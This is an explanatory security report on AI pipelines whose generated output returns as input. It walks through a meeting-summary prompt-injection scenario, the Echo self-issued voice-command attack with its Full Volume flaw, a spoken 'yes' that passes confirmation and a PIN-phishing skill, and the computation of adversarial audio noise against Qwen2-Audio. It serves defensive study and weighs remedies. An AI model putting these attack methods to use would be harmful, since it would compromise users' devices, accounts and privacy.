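# Security of AI pipelines that reuse generated output as input

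## How generated output returns as input and why it is trusted

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which the output of one component, or stage, becomes the input of the next. A stage might be a speech recogniser, a language model or a memory store. A re-entry occurs when generated output returns to a model as input, either immediately or after storage. (Training a new model on generated data is a different risk, because it changes the model's weights rather than the input of a running system.) Re-entry matters for security because developers tend to check external input but trust the output of their own software. An attacker who can influence one stage may therefore have more authority at the next than at the first.

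A company might use AI to turn recordings of its meetings into audio summaries. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, a language model summarises the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the summary into a sound file, which the company stores so that staff can listen on the way to work. A week later a second system, an assistant that can send email for an employee, opens the file, transcribes it and carries out the follow-up tasks.

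| Stage | What it receives | What it produces | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Recording of the meeting | Transcript | None |
| Summarising model | Transcript | Written summary | First |
| Speech synthesiser | Written summary | Sound file, which goes into storage | Second |
| Second assistant's speech recogniser | Stored sound file | New transcript | Third |
| Second assistant's language model | New transcript | Emails and other actions | Fourth |

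Suppose a guest from another firm joined the meeting and asked, in passing, for the price list to be sent to an address he named. The guest has no company account and cannot log in to the email assistant. After two re-entries, his request is in a company file, spoken in a synthetic voice the company chose, among the follow-ups the staff agreed on. After two more re-entries, it reaches the model that can send email.

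### One stream of tokens

The email assistant is an agent, a language model that acts through tools, often over many steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds to the usual definition the condition that people check on the agent far less often than it acts. A reader can usually correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may act on the same error before anyone notices, and the action may be hard to reverse.

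*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a database and reason about a plan. It then generates a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its arguments. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the context, the text that the model processes before each step. The loop then starts again.

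An agent's output therefore also returns as input in ways other than the four in the table. OpenAI (2025) documents these in its guide to Harmony, the message format of its gpt-oss models. After each reply, the application adds the model's answer to the conversation history, which becomes part of the next input. If the model called a tool while reasoning, the application also passes back the reasoning so the model can continue from it. Once the model has given a final answer, the application should drop the reasoning that led to it.

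All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Role tags separate the messages and mark whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In Harmony, the tags are special tokens in the same sequence as the text they describe. An ordinary program receives different kinds of input through separate channels, but an agent, as Wang and colleagues point out, keeps everything in a single context, separated only by these tags.

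Prompt injection means placing text, sound or images in a model's input so that the model treats them as instructions. It is possible because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve him, and the model may comply, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'" and no built-in distinction between an instruction and the data it applies to. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which about one in four attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. That model is several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current rates, but newer models still receive instructions and data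 in a single stream.

### What a role tag settles

Developers try to make up for the missing distinction by training models to rank the roles. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages first, then developer messages, user messages, and tool output, and reports that this training makes them more robust to injections in tool output. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives no authority to tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text, or an image or sound inside someone else's message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 revision of the Spec, mostly on other subjects. The Harmony guide ranks the model's own messages above tool output, so a sentence gains a little weight if it returns as the model's earlier message rather than as tool output.

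In theory, then, the guest's request should carry no authority when it reaches the email assistant. But two problems would remain even if models never ignored the tags.

According to the OpenAI Model Spec, the application always sets the role tag. Developers may submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated, and the user role also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A role tag therefore shows where the application put the text, not necessarily who wrote it. If the email assistant fetches the new transcript through a tool, the transcript has no authority. If a programmer pastes the same transcript, unquoted, into the user's message, it has the employee's authority, because the Model Spec counts unquoted plain text in a user message as a possible instruction.

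The other difficulty is that the assistant is supposed to act on the follow-ups. Under the Model Spec, a higher-ranking instruction can delegate authority to material that has none. An employee who asks the assistant to deal with the action items in the meeting summary delegates authority to all of them, including the guest's. Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent because the agent has to learn from its surroundings what to do. They find that most prompt injection benchmarks leave such tasks out, and that many defences look effective on those benchmarks because they suppress the context. A pipeline meant to pass work from one stage to the next cannot suppress that context and still do its job.

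### The barriers that outside input meets

In security engineering, a trust boundary is the line where data enters a more trusted part of a system from a less trusted part or from outside, and checks belong there. A barrier, in the broad sense, is anything that weakens, checks or marks input from outside. Barriers may be physical, procedural or based on labels.

The physical barrier applies to sound and images. A voice in a room must cross the air to a microphone, and echo, noise and distance degrade it on the way. Ordinary speech survives because people and microphones are made for it. The barrier works against subtler material, such as a recording with small changes that mislead a model but that a listener would miss, because the air removes some of those changes. A sound file passed from one program to another skips this barrier. In the meeting pipeline, the guest's voice crosses the air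 once, to reach the first microphone, and the synthetic voice never does.

Procedural barriers include logins, filters and human approval. Internal hand-offs often bypass such checks by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a documentation page for developers who build agents with its software kit, states that input guardrails, the automatic checks on incoming requests, cover the first agent in a chain and no other. Output guardrails check just the final answer that leaves the system, so an agent in the middle of the chain gets neither. The page recommends placing a check next to the tool that causes the side effect. A human approval requirement applies wherever in the chain the tool sits, so a company that requires a person to confirm each outgoing email still has that check, however many stages the request has passed through. The email assistant in the example starts a week later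 as a separate job, which would make it first in its own chain, so it could have an input check too, but only if someone decided that a file from the company's own storage needed one.

Mendhak's post *LLM output is malicious user input* recommends that programmers validate a model's output exactly as they would validate text typed by a stranger. It concedes that this "may feel a bit silly" because the calls that produce and consume the output are next to each other in the programmer's own code, which explains why few people would do it.

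Labelling means marking material as external with a role tag, quotation marks or a note on its origin. This barrier usually fails because detail is lost. A transcript may show the guest's name beside the guest's words, but a summary that merges ten speakers into one paragraph drops the name, and a single synthetic voice then reads every sentence in the same tone. If this audio is transcribed, the new transcript may well be correctly tagged as the output of a transcription tool, but that tag describes only the last step. Material handed off internally does not pass through the air, but it may still carry labels, depending on what each stage keeps.

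### How an attacker influences output that he does not write

The guest used the simplest route, in which a stage passes on the attacker's content. The recogniser transcribed his words and the summariser listed them as a request, both correctly. A monitor that looks for models behaving strangely would detect nothing until the last stage, which acts on a harmless report of what someone said.

An attacker can also make a stage produce content he chooses. He might hide an instruction in a document that the summariser processes along with the transcript, so that the summary includes a decision nobody at the meeting made. In this case a model does make an error early in the pipeline, and comparing the summary with the recording could expose it. But because the summariser composed the words that reach the email assistant, they may appear nowhere in the attacker's document, and a filter that searches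 later stages for the attacker's text would then miss them.

An attacker can also alter the stored object without touching the models. Anyone who can write to the folder with the sound files can replace one, and anyone who can edit a saved conversation can insert a message under the assistant's role. Checks on the summariser's output do not catch this because they ran before the change. Ordinary file permissions and cryptographic signatures on the files protect against such changes, but not against carried or steered content, which the pipeline itself writes to storage with valid permissions.

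### Second-order injection and the confused deputy

Web applications have a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the database executes them as part of the site's own query. TechnicalInfo's *Second-order Code Injection*, a white paper by Gunter Ollmann, describes a delayed version, in which the application stores the hostile code and later retrieves and executes it. In one example, a customer puts code into his own address field, which the website barely checks because no other customer will see it. He then phones the help desk, and the code runs inside the company when a member of staff opens his record in an internal program. According to the paper, such support programs often trust their data "to be secure or already sanitised".

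The flaw is common in ordinary software. *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Dahse and Holz, 2014) describes a program that matches the places where an application saves data with the places where it loads that data. The program found 159 second-order vulnerabilities in six popular web applications.

Ollmann's advice applies almost unchanged to AI pipelines: data that is safe for one component may be unsafe for another, so each component that retrieves stored data should clean it for its own use. However, data passed to a language model cannot be cleaned completely. A database accepts parameterised queries, which deliver the command and the values separately, so it can never execute a value as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent and may never have one. Dahse and Holz could also match saving with loading because a database returns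 the same characters it received, whereas a summariser rewrites the text, which may remove the attack or preserve its meaning without keeping a single original phrase.

The other precedent concerns authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write usage statistics to its own directory, which held the company's billing records too. When a user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy explains that the compiler acted on authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using to open a given file.

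The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it handles the guest's request with the employee's permissions. Hardy also noticed that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. Similarly, the meeting summaries did no harm while only people listened to them. They became dangerous when someone added an agent that could send email, even though the summariser had not changed.

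Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user supplies a capability for the debugging file and the company supplies one for the statistics file, so the compiler cannot mix them up. This works because a compiler follows fixed code, which can be written to present the right token each time. A language model determines whom it is acting for by processing text that the attacker may have influenced, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable". Capabilities remain useful outside the model, where ordinary code can limit the assistant to writing to people who attended the meeting and work for the company.

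David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A model that handles mail from strangers would lose every tool the company would not give a stranger. In the meeting pipeline, the rule would remove the email tool as soon as the guest's words arrived, if something still linked them to the guest. By then, their immediate source is the company's own sound file. To apply the rule after a re-entry, the company needs a provenance label, a record kept outside the model of which sources influenced a piece of data.

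## A smart speaker that obeys commands from its own loudspeaker

An attack on a smart speaker needs only one re-entry, compared with the four that the guest's request went through in the meeting pipeline before it reached a model that could send email. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that Amazon's Echo speakers accept self-issued commands, which a device plays through its own loudspeaker and then carries out. This attack uses only the victim's loudspeaker, while most earlier attacks on smart speakers required the attacker to have a second one near the target.

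An Echo listens continuously for a wake word, usually "Alexa". Once it detects the word, it records what follows and sends the recording to Amazon's cloud service, which transcribes the command and carries it out through the owner's account. The service can switch lights, place calls, buy goods and open skills, which are voice apps that run on a server rather than on the Echo. Esposito's doctoral thesis, *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (2023), identifies poor protection of the voice channel as the main weakness of such devices. The owner logs in with a password when setting up the Echo, but after that the Echo takes commands from anyone it can hear. Most voice-controlled devices can learn to tell household members apart, but the owner cannot give each member different permissions. The cloud service therefore treated a command from the Echo's own loudspeaker exactly like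 one from the owner.

Esposito and colleagues trace the idea to two papers from 2014. Jang and colleagues found that any program on a Windows computer could start the built-in speech recognition, so malware with few privileges could play spoken commands and gain administrator rights. On Android phones, they recorded the owner's authentication phrase and replayed it. Diao and colleagues wrote Android malware that needed no permissions and played voice commands to Google Voice Search when the owner was not listening. Unlike the attack on the Echo, both attacks required a malicious program on the victim's device.

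### Two ways to make an Echo play a recording

The attacker first has to get a recording to play on the Echo's loudspeaker. Esposito and colleagues tried three ways and found that the attack works only if the Echo keeps playing the recording after it detects the wake word. Otherwise, the rest of the command never reaches the microphone. This ruled out putting a sound file in a skill's spoken reply, because the Echo pauses the file as soon as it hears the wake word.

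Bluetooth worked as a way to play commands through an Echo, which can serve as a wireless speaker for a phone or laptop. Pairing requires no PIN and takes about 25 seconds near the device. The attacker can then leave and reconnect days later from within radio range.

The other working route was a radio station. Amazon let developers publish skills that play a live stream, so an attacker could run a station and broadcast commands to every Echo tuned to it. The attacker had to trick each user into opening the skill, for instance by giving it a name that Alexa would confuse with that of a legitimate skill. Amazon reviewed skills before publication, but developers could later change the code on their servers without a new review. Such skills were available only in the United States, so the team, based in Britain and Italy, took its measurements over Bluetooth.

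On both routes, the Echo receives the recording as audio to play, like a song. It treats the recording as a command only when its microphone picks up the playback.

### The volume drop and the flaw that removed it

When an Echo detects its wake word during playback, it lowers the volume, which makes it easier to hear a person speaking over music. This feature unintentionally hindered the attack, because the Echo played the wake word at the set volume but the command after it much more quietly, often too quietly for Alexa to recognise.

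The barrier was incomplete because the Echo needs a moment to recognise the wake word, and the recording keeps playing at the set volume until it does. Short commands therefore often worked. Fast synthetic voices could fit in longer commands than slow ones, but none could fit in a phone number.

During the Bluetooth tests, the volume sometimes did not drop, which the researchers traced to a bug they named the Full Volume Vulnerability. One ordinary voice command should have ended the Bluetooth stream but did not. The team believes the Echo's software still registered the playback as finished, so it did not lower the volume at the next wake word. For the rest of that stream, every command played at the set volume from beginning to end. The bug did not affect the radio route.

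To measure the effect, the team recorded seven phrases in each of ten synthetic voices from Google and played them on a third-generation Echo Dot at volume 5 out of 10. Nearby objects reflect sound back to the microphone, so the researchers tried three placements: with nothing near the device (open), a few centimetres from a wall (wall), and with at least two obstacles within 8 centimetres (small). They converted success rates to scores from 0 to 10, rounding up, so a rate of 23% scores 3. Each score is based on few attempts, an average of 12 according to the paper, and 10 or 20, depending on the command, according to Esposito.

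The table gives the scores of the three best voices for the commands that the volume drop affected most. Each cell lists the scores for the open, wall and small placements, in that order.

| Command | Voice | With the volume drop | With the Full Volume flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a malicious skill | A | 0, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 10 |
| | E | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 6, 4 |
| | I | 0, 6, 2 | 6, 6, 10 |
| Call a saved contact | A | 2, 8, 8 | 10, 8, 9 |
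| | E | 0, 4, 6 | 0, 4, 6 |
| | I | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 8, 9 |
| Dial a phone number | A | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 4, 10 |
| | E | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2 |
| | I | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

No voice could dial a number with the volume drop in place. When the flaw prevented the drop, voice A succeeded in all three placements, and almost always in the small one. Voices E and I still failed nearly every time, so volume cannot have been the only obstacle. However, an attacker can choose the voice that works best.

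The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 99%, but that figure holds only for the small placement with the Full Volume flaw. In the other two placements, the success rate averaged above 50%. The small placement seems to be common, since 10 of the 18 Echo owners the team surveyed kept their device that way.

Raising the Echo's volume did not reliably help the attacker, although at settings below 3, the further drop in volume made most long commands inaudible. The Echo also stopped responding to some recordings after they were played many times in a short period. The researchers suspect this was a defence against replayed speech, but changing the pitch slightly or waiting a few minutes got past it.

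### Lights, calls, purchases and a spoken "yes"

The team then used the Full Volume flaw on its own accounts to test what an attacker could do. It switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts and changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9. It placed calls in 11 of 15 attempts, and Alexa misheard the number in the other four. All five purchases went through, though Alexa ordered the wrong product in one. A call is probably the most serious of these, because it lets the attacker listen to the room. An owner can cancel an unwanted purchase after Amazon emails them about it. The team also warns about door locks and heating, but lights were the only household appliances in this test.

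Alexa asked for confirmation before calls and purchases, and sometimes before the other actions. The attacker only had to add a spoken "yes" about six seconds after the command. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Alexa through Alexa's Speech* quotes a description of this step as "trivial". A confirmation question can catch a misheard command or a user's slip, but it cannot stop someone who controls the sound in the room, because the Echo hears the command and the answer through the same microphone and does not check who gives the answer. The human approval that OpenAI recommends for agents protects a user only if the attacker cannot supply it. A button on the Echo or a prompt on the owner's phone would have met that condition.

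Some sensitive functions require a spoken PIN. To show how an attacker might learn it, the researchers built a skill called Mask Attack that impersonates Alexa. A self-issued command opens it. A skill normally closes if the user says nothing for eight seconds, and Amazon's rules limit the silence within a reply to ten seconds. But Amazon's software added up consecutive pauses incorrectly, so a single reply could contain more than an hour of silence, during which the skill stayed open.

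Anything the user said in that time went to Mask Attack, even a request for a different skill. The attacker's server turned the request into synthetic speech, sent it to Amazon's real voice service, transcribed the spoken answer and passed the text back for the Echo to read out. This took about five seconds. The attacker could record what the user asked, alter the answer, or add a question, such as a request for the PIN. If the user said "Alexa, stop", only Mask Attack closed, and the stream that had opened it kept running.

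### What people at home noticed

In June 2021 the researchers tested the attack in three Italian households with two participants each. They put their own device where each family's Echo had been and described the visit as a usability test.

Pairing by Bluetooth took 25 seconds on average, and nobody noticed. The researchers later reconnected and issued commands from outside all three homes, 3 to 8 metres away and through one or two walls. When they reconnected while the participants were nearby, the Echo announced the connection aloud. Half the participants worked out what had happened, but none suspected an attack. One asked Alexa whether it was connected to something and got no useful answer.

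The commands themselves were much easier to notice. Everyone in the same room or an adjacent room heard them, although one participant behind a closed door in an adjacent room thought someone was talking outside. Nobody in a more distant room could make out a command. The attacker therefore has to act when the owner is out, asleep or at the other end of the home.

Mask Attack captured all 41 commands that the participants gave. The participants all noticed slow replies and some wrong ones, which they attributed to a bug. One person restarted the Echo because its light was blinking. The others kept using it until the researchers stopped the test.

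These results are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed in other homes. Esposito acknowledges that, because of the pandemic, he recruited people who already knew him. They may have been more willing than most to leave a visitor alone with the device for the 25 seconds the Bluetooth route requires.

The survey of 18 owners, which included the six participants, asked about habits that could stop the attack or expose it. Twelve never switched off the microphone, and only two did so even "sometimes". Five knew that a green light means a call is in progress. Eight used their Echo as a Bluetooth speaker, so a connection announcement might not alarm them. The average volume was 4.7, close to the setting in the main tests. Esposito and colleagues conclude from these answers that most of the attack's limitations are theoretical. A survey of 18 people, 14 of them in Italy, is too little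 evidence for that, and they themselves treat the audible commands as a real limitation.

A disguised command would remove that limitation. The team tried adversarial recordings, which were songs with a command hidden in small changes that can be lost as the sound travels through air. With suitable settings, 83.5% of the recordings activated the Echo when another loudspeaker played them. When the Echo played them itself, at most 2% of the recordings made from any one song at a given setting triggered a complete command, and only in the small placement. Recordings that had succeeded worked again in about 15% of replays. The team judged the recordings too unreliable for a real attack.

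Attackers may also be able to hide commands in very high-pitched sound. *CVE-2023-33248*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes second- and third-generation Echo Dots that accepted many commands between 16 and 22 kHz, a range that adults often cannot hear. It is unclear from the entry whether an Echo's own loudspeaker could play such commands.

### What Amazon fixed

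The team reported the self-issue problem, the Full Volume flaw and the miscounted pauses to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated the report as medium severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), the vulnerability record as published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the self-issue problem a critical score of 9.8 out of 10. That score assumes that the attacker can work over the internet without the user's help. But the radio route required the user to open a skill, and the Bluetooth route requires the attacker to be nearby, so Amazon's rating is more reasonable than the gap between the two ratings suggests.

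Between December 2021 and January 2022, Amazon deployed fixes that stopped the radio route and the long silences from working as the team had demonstrated. The radio route was the only one that could reach many homes at once. In May 2023, Esposito wrote that Amazon had still not properly addressed the Bluetooth route, and he lists no fix for the Full Volume flaw.

All the measured scores come from a third-generation Echo Dot. The researchers confirmed that the fourth generation was also vulnerable, but expected different success rates. Esposito leaves other makers' speakers to future research. The scores therefore cannot be applied to Google's or Apple's devices, or to Alexa+, Amazon's later assistant built on language models. A tester would have to check what happens to playback on each of these after the wake word and whether the system can recognise its own sound.

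### Three remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is for the Echo to ignore wake words in its own output. A second detector could scan whatever the device is about to play and cancel any wake word it finds. Patents for this idea already existed. Another existing patent covered checking the direction of the sound, since a self-issued wake word should reach the microphones from several directions at once. The researchers could not establish whether Amazon already used the Echo Dot's four microphones in this way, but if it did, the check did not stop the attack. Esposito points out that a second detector might need more memory than a small speaker has. Moving it to the cloud would mean sending Amazon everything the device plays, including music streamed from a guest's phone.

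Liveness detection tries to tell whether a sound comes from a living person or a loudspeaker. Some detectors check for energy at very low frequencies, between about 20 and 60 Hz, where loudspeakers produce more than a human voice does. Others use an extra sensor to detect the airflow of speech. Such checks would block self-issued commands and many other attacks, though Esposito cites work in which attackers fooled some detectors by speaking through a tube. His main objection is that liveness detection would lock out some people with severe speech impairments, who talk to their smart speakers through devices that generate a synthetic voice.

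Automatic speaker verification compares a voice with those the system has learned. It should reject a command in one of Google's standard voices, unless the owner uses a speech device with the same voice. Alexa could already learn its users' voices, but Amazon did not use the feature to restrict actions. Researchers have also repeatedly fooled verification systems with imitated or altered speech. Esposito and colleagues suggest training such a system on self-issued recordings from all three placements. It would then learn to recognize both users' voices and the sound of a loudspeaker in the same case as the microphone.

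Esposito's own remedy, also presented in *Protecting Voice-Controllable Devices Against Self-Issued Voice Commands* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2023), compares the microphone recording with the audio the device is playing. If a person speaks over a song, the recording contains both the song and the voice. If the command is part of the playback, the recording closely matches the played file, and the device should discard the command. Synthetic voices from outside the device are still accepted, so people who depend on one can keep using the system.

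A direct comparison of the two sound waves fails because the room adds echoes and noise. Esposito therefore converts both into spectrograms, which are images of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. One neural network, $f$, turns the spectrogram of the played sound $p$ and that of the recorded sound $r$ into two lists of 20 numbers. The detector then calculates the distance between the lists:

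$$d = \lVert f(p) - f(r) \rVert_2$$

If $d$ is greater than 0.4, the detector accepts the command as coming from outside. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-Y)\,d^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Y\,\max(0,\,1-d)^2$$

Here $Y$ is 0 for a self-issued command and 1 for a command from a person. When $Y$ is 0, only the first term counts, and training pulls the two lists together. When $Y$ is 1, training pushes them apart until the distance between them reaches 1.

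Esposito made 70 pairs of played and recorded sound, trained the network on 35 of them plus altered copies, and tested it on the other 35. Over ten training runs, the network classified an average of 97% of the test pairs correctly. This overstates its accuracy, because he took the best result of each run on those same 35 pairs.

The detector performed worse under new conditions. It still accepted about 90% of genuine commands, including those in a synthetic voice from another loudspeaker. But it caught only 7 of 10 self-issued commands when Esposito raised the background noise or moved the device to another room, and only 4 of 10 when he changed the playback volume from 5 to 3 or 7. This sensitivity to volume is a serious weakness, because anyone who can give an Echo commands, even through its own loudspeaker, can change its volume.

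The detector also needed more memory than a third-generation Echo Dot has. On a small computer of similar power, it added about four seconds to each reply. The delay was well under a second in the cloud, where Esposito recommends running the detector, but the Echo would then have to send Amazon both the recorded command and the sound it was playing at the time.

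## An audio attack delivered as a file and through the air

When the Echo played songs with hidden commands, the short path from its loudspeaker to its microphone ruined nearly all the commands. A sound file passed between programs skips that path. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested how much this matters by giving a model adversarial noise both as a file and through the air.

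Adversarial noise is sound that an attacker computes to cause a chosen mistake in a model, while a person hears only background noise. The researchers used it against Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model from 2024 that takes sound directly as input, without a separate transcript. Its encoder, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a language model then writes text from them.

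### Computing the noise

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that a small change to any recording could make the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe it as any phrase they chose. Sadasivan and colleagues apply the same idea to a language model. They choose a target sentence and search for a sound that makes the model as likely as possible to write it. For a sound $x$, a text prompt $s$ and a target of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, they minimise

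$$L(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid x, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The quantity $L$ is the perplexity of the target sentence. It equals 1 if the model is certain to write every token of the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. The condition on the right limits how loud the noise can be at any instant. The loudest value a file can hold is 1, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 caps the noise at one hundredth of that.

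The search requires the model's weights, which the researchers use to compute how a tiny change at each point of the sound would affect $L$. They repeatedly adjust the whole sound in the direction that lowers $L$ and trim whatever exceeds the limit. Anyone can get the weights of an open model such as Qwen2-Audio, but not those of a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Sadasivan and colleagues leave open how well their noise would work on models other than the one they computed it for.

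### The same model, with and without the air

For the file test, the researchers chose three target sentences: a wake phrase, the wake phrase with an order to delete the user's calendar events, and the wake phrase with an order to send money. For each target, they made two-second and four-second noises with $\epsilon$ at both 0.01 and 0.1, for a total of 12 settings. The model received only the noise, with no speech and an empty text prompt. They generated ten answers per setting, each with a different random seed, and all 120 met the criterion for success, an exact match with the target.

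The model had no calendar or bank account to act on, so the test measured control over its text output. The researchers call this a basic scenario, without the wake-word detector or password check that a real assistant might have. But if the next stage of a pipeline acts on that text, controlling it may be all the attacker needs.

For the air test, the researchers played four seconds of noise from a laptop, recorded it with a phone and gave the recording to the model. Noise computed as before never produced the target. A recording starts at a different moment from the original file and includes other sounds from the room, and the loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies.

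The researchers therefore simulated such changes during the search. At each step they applied random changes $A$ to the noise and minimised $L(A(x))$ instead of $L(x)$, which favours noise that still works after many distortions. They tried shifting the noise in time, adding random noise, and spectral masking, which deletes random bands of frequencies.

| Preparation for the air | Success rate |
|---|---|
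| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and spectral masking | 70% |
| Time shifts, spectral masking and added noise | 100% |

These percentages again come from only ten seeds, so the difference between seven successes and ten could easily be due to chance, and a true success rate of about 70% could still produce ten successes in a row. The seeds also vary only the model's choice of words, so they are not ten separate recordings. Sadasivan and colleagues name one laptop and one phone, but don't give the distance between them. Their test proves that prepared noise can work when played through the air, but it is weak evidence of how often it would work in other rooms.

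### How much protection the air gives

Older experiments on speech recognisers gave conflicting results on this. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, hid three short phrases in two clips of music and attacked DeepSpeech. They prepared their changes to the music using echoes recorded in many rooms and random noise, and kept the changes between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where playback distorted them less. For every combination of clip and phrase, they found a version that succeeded in all ten plays, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. They had hundreds of intermediate versions to choose from, so a typical version would do worse. None of the 25 people who listened to each clip could make out the phrase unprompted, though between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal.

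Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, had far less success. They tried to replace the words in 50 recordings of read speech with four target sentences. When they did not prepare the audio for playback through the air, the attack worked as a file in 94.5% of cases, but none of these files produced the target after simulated echo and noise. Preparing the audio for playback helped in the simulation, where the shortest sentence came out correctly 86% of the time. In a real office, with the microphone 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker, the same attack never produced the exact sentence. The success rate rose to 8.4% after they matched the simulated echo more closely to the office.

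The tasks differed, which may explain part of the gap. Ettenhofer and colleagues had to override a spoken sentence, whereas Sadasivan and colleagues played noise that had no speech to compete with. The simulations also differed. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that theirs left out the distortion added by the loudspeaker and microphone. Their suspicion fits the other two experiments, in which the attack worked only after the researchers accounted for lost frequencies, by masking them at random or avoiding them.

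Across the experiments, noise that was not prepared for playback almost always worked as a file but failed after real or simulated playback. An attacker who plays the audio through the air must therefore do extra work, and the result may still depend on the room. An attacker who can deliver a file avoids both problems.

Sadasivan and colleagues also computed noise that merely spoils the model's transcription of someone else's speech. They tested it on 2,000 short clips delivered as files, and on 25 clips played through the air with four seeds each. In the file tests, 55% of words differed from the clean transcript with the louder version, compared with 21% with random noise of similar loudness. Through the air, the average perplexity of the transcripts was about 14 with adversarial noise and 3 with random noise. Telling the model in its system prompt to ignore background noise lowered the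 adversarial figure only to 12, and the noise that produced the wake phrase still succeeded every time. Such an instruction is therefore a weak substitute for a defense that acts before the audio reaches the model.

### Resampling, noise reduction and compression

The researchers then looked for processing that would remove the noise before it reached the model. They tested both the original file and the phone's recording of the noise for the wake phrase, which they had already prepared to be played through the air.

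| Processing | Setting | Success with the file | Success with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of sampling rate | None | 100% | 100% |
| | 0.8 or 1.2 times the original | 100% | 0% |
| | 0.4, 0.6 or 1.4 times the original | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction | 25%, 50% or 75% | 100% | 100% |
| | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec compression | 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| | 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

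The attack was more fragile when played through the air and recorded than when delivered as a file. Every change of sampling rate stopped the recorded version, probably because the air had already distorted the attack's noise so much that a little more distortion was enough. Ordinary noise reduction had no effect until the researchers set it to full strength, and even then the file version succeeded in seven out of ten runs.

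EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound and then rebuilds it with some loss of fine detail, worked best. At four of the five settings, it completely stopped the attack from both the file and the recording. But these results cover one target phrase, and Sadasivan and colleagues do not report how much each kind of processing harmed normal speech. A company would need to know that before compressing every file to 1.5 kilobits per second.

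The researchers also warn that the results assume an attacker who does not know about the processing. In their experiments, shifting the noise in time made it fail unless they had included time shifts when computing it. An attacker who knows that a company uses EnCodec could likewise include EnCodec when computing the noise. The researchers expect that this would probably work, though they did not try it.

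### What an attacker can control in a synthesised file

The spoken summary in the meeting pipeline stays a file and is never played through the air. An attacker might control the words the synthesiser reads, the voice it uses, or the stored file.

Controlling the words is the easiest and needs no adversarial noise, because good speech components deliver the guest's request intact.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of what synthetic speech can make an agent do. The researchers synthesised both a user's request and an attacker's command, disguised the command in one of ten ways, such as speeding it up or translating it, and overlaid the two. They gave the mixed audio to 11 audio models with simulated tools. Averaged over all the disguises, the models followed the attacker in 49% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69%. The lowest rate was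 27%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but that model completed only 42% of the users' requests even without an attack, so it may have understood less. Another language model helped judge the results, so the rates may contain some error. The commands came from outside the system, so the test covers the step from synthetic speech to a tool call but not the reuse of the system's own output as input.

The voice is a less useful route for an attacker. *De-AntiFake* (2025) explains that voice-cloning systems turn a reference clip of a speaker into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and then generate speech to match. An attacker who supplies the clip can influence how the output sounds. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) kept the sentence fixed and tuned the embedding's 256 numbers directly so that the cloned speech would fool speaker verification. This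 worked fairly well against the system used for tuning but generally did not carry over to others. Such an attack could matter if the email assistant trusted certain voices, but it does not change the transcript. There seems to be no published demonstration of a reference clip that makes a recogniser transcribe the synthesised speech as different words.

An attacker with access to the synthesiser's internals could achieve that mismatch. *ALIF* (2024) describes a method that alters the features a synthesiser derives from its text, before it turns them into sound. People cannot understand the resulting speech, but commercial recognisers transcribe it as the attacker's command. Few attackers would have that much control over a company's synthesiser, and any who did could change its text instead.

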